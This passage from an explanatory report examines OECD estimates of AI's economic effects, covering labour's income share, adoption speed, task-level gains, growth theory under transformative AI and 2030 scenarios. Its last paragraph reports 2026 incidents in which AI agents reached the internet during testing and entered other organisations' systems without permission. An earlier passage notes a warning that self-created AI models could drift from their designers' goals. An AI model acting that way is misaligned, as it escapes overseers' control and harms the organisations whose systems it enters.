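Evidence from employers directly supports the case for training. In the 2022 surveys, lack of skills was the second most common barrier to adopting AI, after cost. The OECD also reports that half of small and medium-sized firms not using generative AI cite lack of skills as a barrier. In the productivity model, raising adoption from 23% to 40% of firms would increase the estimated productivity gain by about three-quarters.

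The support for easier movement is mostly theoretical, as in the example of legal services and care. To relieve labour shortages, the OECD also recommends simplifying occupational licences and non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival firm. The same reforms would also help people leave a sector that AI has made more productive.

The evidence for social dialogue is correlational. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which presents the 2022 survey results, reports that training and consultation are both associated with better outcomes for workers. Employers who consult their staff may also be better employers in other ways, so the surveys cannot show how much consultation itself helps.

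Faster adoption could also make the adjustment harder. If AI reduces hiring at the firms that use it, as in Denmark, a government that speeds up adoption will need its retraining programmes to work sooner. The OECD recognises part of this problem: it wants governments to monitor the effect on employment, and in the December *Economic Outlook* it advises them to be ready to support people who change jobs.

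### What if labour's share of income fell?

All this advice assumes that most people will keep earning their living from work. Retraining helps if another occupation needs workers, and collective bargaining helps if employers still depend on the people they bargain with. The productivity model includes a similar assumption, because it holds labour's share of income at about two-thirds.

If AI raised output by 14% over ten years, as in the OECD's most favourable scenario, but labour's share of income fell from two-thirds to one-half, total pay would be about 15% lower than without AI. Governments that depend on income tax and social contributions would collect less from wages just as more people needed support. They would have to decide whether to tax profits and capital more heavily, and whether unemployment benefits designed for short gaps between jobs could support people for longer.

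The OECD's advice on AI and work gives these decisions little attention. An OECD presentation on spreading the benefits of AI lists training, social dialogue and frameworks for responsible use. The conclusion to the first chapter of the 2026 *Employment Outlook* discusses unemployment benefits, minimum wages and collective bargaining, but mainly as responses to inflation, energy costs and economic uncertainty. It does not consider how governments would raise revenue or support incomes if AI sharply reduced labour's share of income.

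Politicians who draw on the OECD's work have gone a little further. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) presents a draft resolution for the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Delegations from OECD countries outside the Council join the assembly for debates on the OECD. The draft, which a committee adopted on 8 September 2026, repeats much of the OECD's advice on skills and mobility. It also calls for collective bargaining to share the gains from AI, shorter working hours and voluntary schemes that give employees shares in their companies. Employee shares would give some workers an income from capital but do little for people who cannot find a job.

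### How others use the figures

The draft resolution also changes the meaning of the 27% figure by citing it in a paragraph on AI's effect on employment without explaining that it covers other automation technologies too. In the next sentence, the resolution notes that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. The first sentence is mainly about low- and middle-skill work and the second mainly about professional work, but a reader would naturally assume that both describe the same jobs.

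Press coverage also omits qualifications from reassuring findings. Lichtenberg, writing in *Fortune*, summarises the June *Economic Outlook* as showing that "AI is not killing jobs", although the OECD's statement concerns only widespread displacement at the level of whole industries. Lichtenberg also mentions rising unemployment among young people in roles exposed to AI.

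## Which assumptions keep the change gradual, and does the OECD consider transformative AI?

The OECD economists assume that AI's capabilities stay close to those of 2023, that the gain on each task is 30%, and that AI spreads no faster than mobile phones did. They also leave out any speed-up in research. They have a reason for each choice, but together these choices exclude transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most or all human cognitive work or otherwise changes growth far more than earlier technologies did. A separate OECD team considers such AI plausible by 2030, but its scenarios describe what AI could do and don't estimate how fast economies would grow.

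### Capabilities close to those of 2023

*Miracle or Myth?* estimates the impact of AI that already existed, plus a few measurable additions such as extra software and robots. It accepts that new kinds of AI might overcome weaknesses such as invented answers and bring larger gains, but considers it too early to judge how far that would happen. This approach bases the estimates on evidence, since raters can assess how much a known model speeds up a task but can only guess about a model of 2034. The drawback is that the estimates assume almost no progress in AI over the ten years they cover.

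AI has already moved well past that starting point. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) report in the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* that AI systems went from slightly better than chance in 2023 to better than human experts on a test of doctoral-level science questions. They also cite a comparison on well-specified digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders rated the work of leading systems as equal to or better than a person's 47.6% of the time. By December 2026 the best models often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Hobbs and colleagues list areas where people were still ahead in late 2025, including learning continuously, solving unfamiliar real-world problems and physical work.

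Updating the exposure ratings would change the OECD's results less than this progress might suggest. In finance, the broader ratings already count 80% of tasks as exposed, so raising the figure to 100% would increase the estimated gain by only a quarter. In construction they count 30%, but much of the remaining work is physical. A task also gets the same rating whether a model halves the time it takes or does all of it alone. Most of the difference between a 2023 and a 2026 model would therefore have to appear in the task-level gain.

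### A fixed gain of 30%

The cautious 30% figure is based on experiments that tested AI tools from 2020 to 2023. The model assumes that, throughout the decade to 2034, AI will help with an exposed task as much as it did in those experiments.

This puts a ceiling on the estimates. If AI could speed up every task in the economy and every firm used it, the direct effect would be

0.30 × 1 × 1 = 30% over ten years

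or 1.30^(1/10) − 1 = 2.7% a year.

| Task-level gain | Exposure | Adoption | TFP gain over ten years | TFP growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 40% | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 100% | 60% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.2% |

*Illustrative calculations of the direct effect, before links between sectors.*

Links between sectors would raise these figures, and extra investment would turn the 2.7% into labour productivity growth of about 4% a year. That would be very fast for a rich country, but it requires universal exposure and adoption, and the ceiling would be the same however capable AI became. If one accountant with AI could do the work of ten, output per accountant would rise by 900%, but the gain in the model would still be 30%.

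Experiments with successive models point to a higher number, such as the 175% that *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* projects. But gains tend to shrink between a task and the final product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads did not rise to match. Besides writing code, developers still have to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. If releases are the right measure of output, 30% looks reasonable for programming even with recent AI.

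Studies of whole firms also find smaller effects. *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of AI from before language models became common, which found gains in firms' labour productivity of 0% to 11%. In one study of nine countries, the link between AI and productivity became statistically insignificant in most of them once the researchers accounted for firms' other digital technology. The OECD formula already accounts for some of this shrinkage, because it gives a firm with half its tasks exposed a gain of 15% rather than 30%. The firm studies suggest that gains are smaller still, but they cover older AI.

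The disagreement is therefore largely about the steps that AI does not yet speed up. If future systems can also plan, test and correct their own work, a fixed 30% will become more and more of an underestimate. If the limit is instead customer demand for software, better AI will not remove it.

### Adoption at the pace of earlier technologies

*Miracle or Myth?* gives several reasons to expect firms to adopt AI slowly. To use AI throughout their core business, firms must organise their data, change how they manage work and learn by trial and error. AI companies may also be discounting their services to win customers, and might not be able to keep prices that low. In some occupations, unreliable results or public resistance could keep AI out. The economists acknowledge that their higher adoption rate of 40% may still be conservative, since more than half of households were using the internet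 after ten years.

One objection to assuming gradual adoption is that AI could spread faster than earlier technologies, which needed new equipment in every workplace. Most offices can use AI through the computers and internet connections they already have, and more capable systems could do some of the work of integrating themselves into a business.

Recent data support the objection in part. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, quote OECD figures showing that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. On the S-shaped curve that the OECD economists use, this rise corresponds to an adoption speed (k) of about 0.49. Their fast path for the United States, from 4% of firms in 2024 to about 60% in 2034, corresponds to a speed of only 0.36. If adoption continued from its 2025 level at the recent speed, about 95%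 of firms would be using AI by 2034.

That comparison overstates the case because 20.2% is the share of firms using AI for any purpose, while the OECD model requires regular use in the core business. Firms seem to be trying AI faster than they tried computers, but Xinhua reports that most adopters have yet to reorganise around it.

Preliminary OECD evidence on costs has weakened the worry about discounted prices. *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* ("What AI risks does the global economy face?"), an article by 冯 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the quality-adjusted cost of AI data-centre infrastructure has fallen by 20% since 2023, helped by chips that deliver 49% more computing power per dollar each year. Suppliers could therefore end their discounts without necessarily charging more for the same work.

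Productivity statistics could look weak even if firms were adopting AI quickly. Filippucci and colleagues describe the "productivity J-curve", a theory from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. In this theory, firms adopting a major technology spend heavily on training and reorganisation, but national statistics miss much of that investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are investing and too high later, when the investment pays off. The OECD suggests in its 2026 productivity compendium that recent figures may partly reflect emerging AI effects.

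Faster adoption alone would not make the OECD's estimates transformative. If every American firm adopted AI, instead of the 60% assumed on the fast path, the highest estimate would rise from 1.3 to about 2.2 percentage points a year.

### No faster innovation

All the OECD's ten-year estimates treat AI as a way to produce existing goods and services more efficiently. They leave out the possibility that AI will help people discover new products, medicines and production methods more quickly. Faster discovery could matter more in the long run because it can keep raising output, whereas making a process more efficient raises output only once.

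OECD economists had described this possibility before the first estimates came out. In their April 2024 paper, Filippucci and colleagues compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies:

| | Steam and electricity | Computers and the internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works independently of people | No | To a limited extent | Potentially to an advanced degree |
| Can improve itself | No | No | Yes |
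| Helps people invent things | No | Yes | Yes |

"Self-improvement" covers two processes here. Most current systems adjust their own parameters during training, and some continue to do so in use, as when a pricing algorithm responds to new sales. The economists also see a "distinct future possibility" that AI will create new AI models. They describe this as one route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses human intelligence in nearly all cognitive domains. They warn that successive models could depart from the goals of the first model's designers.

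They use two scenarios from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek to show how faster innovation could affect growth. The baseline is growth of 1.5% a year. In one scenario, AI makes cognitive work 30% more productive. Such work makes up 60% of labour, so productivity rises by 18% (0.30 × 0.60) over ten years, and growth then returns to 1.5%. In the other, AI makes researchers more productive and growth rises permanently to 2.5%.

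| Gain over the baseline after | One-time rise | Permanently faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| 17 years | 18% | 18% |
| 30 years | 18% | 34% |
| 50 years | 18% | 63% |

*Calculated from the two scenarios, taken separately.*

The one-time rise is larger at first, so a ten-year estimate misses most of what faster innovation would add.

Filippucci and colleagues call the assumptions behind the faster growth "fairly optimistic". Raising growth from 1.5% to 2.5% requires researchers to become two-thirds more productive, but Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek assume only a 30% gain for cognitive work in general. The scenario also assumes that every discovery raises productivity with no delay while firms adopt it. If researchers became 30% more productive, the same reasoning would add 0.45 percentage points a year. That is still more than the OECD's lowest estimate for the United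 States, so leaving out innovation is a substantial omission.

It is less certain that the faster growth would be permanent. Some research that Filippucci and colleagues cite suggests that discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out. If so, a single improvement in research productivity would raise growth only for a time, and AI would have to keep improving to sustain the faster growth. Firms may also keep the data behind their AI systems to themselves, which would slow the spread of new ideas.

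The OECD's later papers still treat innovation as a possible extra. *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) discusses it among AI's "upside potentials". In *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, Calvino, Haerle and Liu find early signs that generative AI leads to further innovation, one of the defining features of a general purpose technology. Some of the evidence in the April 2024 paper was about expectations, such as a 2023 survey in which over 80% of researchers thought AI would become useful or essential in their field within a decade. Filippucci and colleagues also cite Babina and colleagues, who found that companies that invested more in AI skills later produced more patents, trademarks and new products. Even if AI speeds up discovery, new drugs and materials still need laboratory work, trials and factories,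 so their effect on productivity would take longer.

### What growth theory allows

The OECD economists note in their October 2025 summary of *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* that growth could be faster and accelerate if AI reached AGI, citing Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). They do not model that case.

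Trammell and Korinek review theories in which AI changes the relationship between labour, capital and growth. Normally a firm that buys more machines eventually needs more workers to run them, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If machines could do all the work, that limit would disappear. In the simplest version, output depends only on capital:

output = A × K

growth = sA − δ

where K is capital, A is output per unit of capital, s is the share of output that people invest, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose A is one-third, people invest 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out. The economy then grows by 1.7% a year indefinitely, without any new technology. If a discovery doubles A, growth rises to 8.3% a year and stays there. In the standard equation behind the OECD's estimates, doubling A makes output per worker much higher but leaves its long-run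 growth rate unchanged.

Growth accelerates if AI also does research, because more output funds more AI researchers, whose discoveries raise A and make output grow even faster. Trammell and Korinek describe capital in these theories as able to "self-replicate" and "self-improve". Labour's share of income usually falls in them, whereas the OECD model holds it constant.

These results depend on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If some essential work still needs a person, or energy and land run short, that bottleneck limits the whole economy, in an extreme form of the Baumol effect. Filippucci and colleagues quote Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who argue that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Trammell and Korinek's review therefore shows that explosive growth is consistent with economic theory, but how likely it is depends on how completely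 AI can replace human work.

Other international institutions have begun to examine the subject. The *Annual Economic Report 2026* from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, has a box on transformative AI, long-term growth and "r-star", the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows an economy.

### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

The OECD addresses transformative AI most directly in a February 2026 paper by Hobbs and colleagues from its foresight unit and its science and technology directorate. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extrapolated trends up to October 2025, then described four ways AI could develop by 2030.

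| Scenario | AI in 2030 | People's role |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but not reliably | Give detailed instructions and check the results |
| Progress slows | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Does many professional digital tasks that take people a month | Set overall directions and limits |
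| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals | Collaborate where necessary, and still do many physical jobs better than robots |

The accelerating scenario has two variants, AGI and superintelligence. Hobbs and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible but assign them no probabilities, because the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress. The scenarios therefore don't show whether the OECD expects AGI by 2030 or considers it unlikely.

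Even in the stalled scenario, AI stays at roughly its late-2025 level, well beyond the 2023 language models in the productivity estimates. The estimates' "expanded capabilities" narrow that gap but fall far short of the accelerating scenario. By the end of 2026, AI had already reached much of what the slowing scenario describes for software in 2030.

Hobbs and colleagues define their scenarios by AI abilities such as language, problem-solving and robotics, and devote no chapter to growth or employment. The OECD's growth figures still come from separate work that varies the speed of AI adoption. Its 2026 report *Foundations for Growth and Competitiveness*, as described by Conversable Economist, presents slow, medium and fast adoption scenarios for the G7. Linking the ability scenarios to growth estimates would require a different task-level productivity gain for each one. The scenario in which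 AI progress accelerates would also require a model in which AI can replace workers and speed up research.

### Losses from AI failures

A box on AI safety in the December 2026 *Economic Outlook* covers another effect that the productivity estimates omit. The OECD models serious AI failures in the United States, from faults in AI built into commercial software to AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The estimated loss is $11 billion to $85 billion per incident, depending on the scenario.

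With US output at about $32 trillion a year, that is between 0.03% and 0.27% of annual GDP. An extra 0.2 percentage points of growth, the bottom of the *Outlook*'s range, would be worth about $64 billion in its first year. One severe failure could cost more than AI's gain in that year, although the loss would happen once and the higher productivity would last. The total cost depends on how often such failures occur.

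Indirect losses could be larger, but the OECD considers them more uncertain. Many organisations rely on the same technology providers, so a fault can spread well beyond the firm where it starts. After cyberattacks on banks, customers have withdrawn deposits and banks have reduced lending, but it is not yet clear whether AI failures would have the same effect.

The box also discusses incidents in 2026 in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, reached the internet during testing and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The OECD warns that such agents may pursue goals in ways their developers did not expect. The OECD therefore already treats AI's autonomy as a source of economic losses, but its productivity estimates assume that AI mainly helps people do their existing tasks 30% better.
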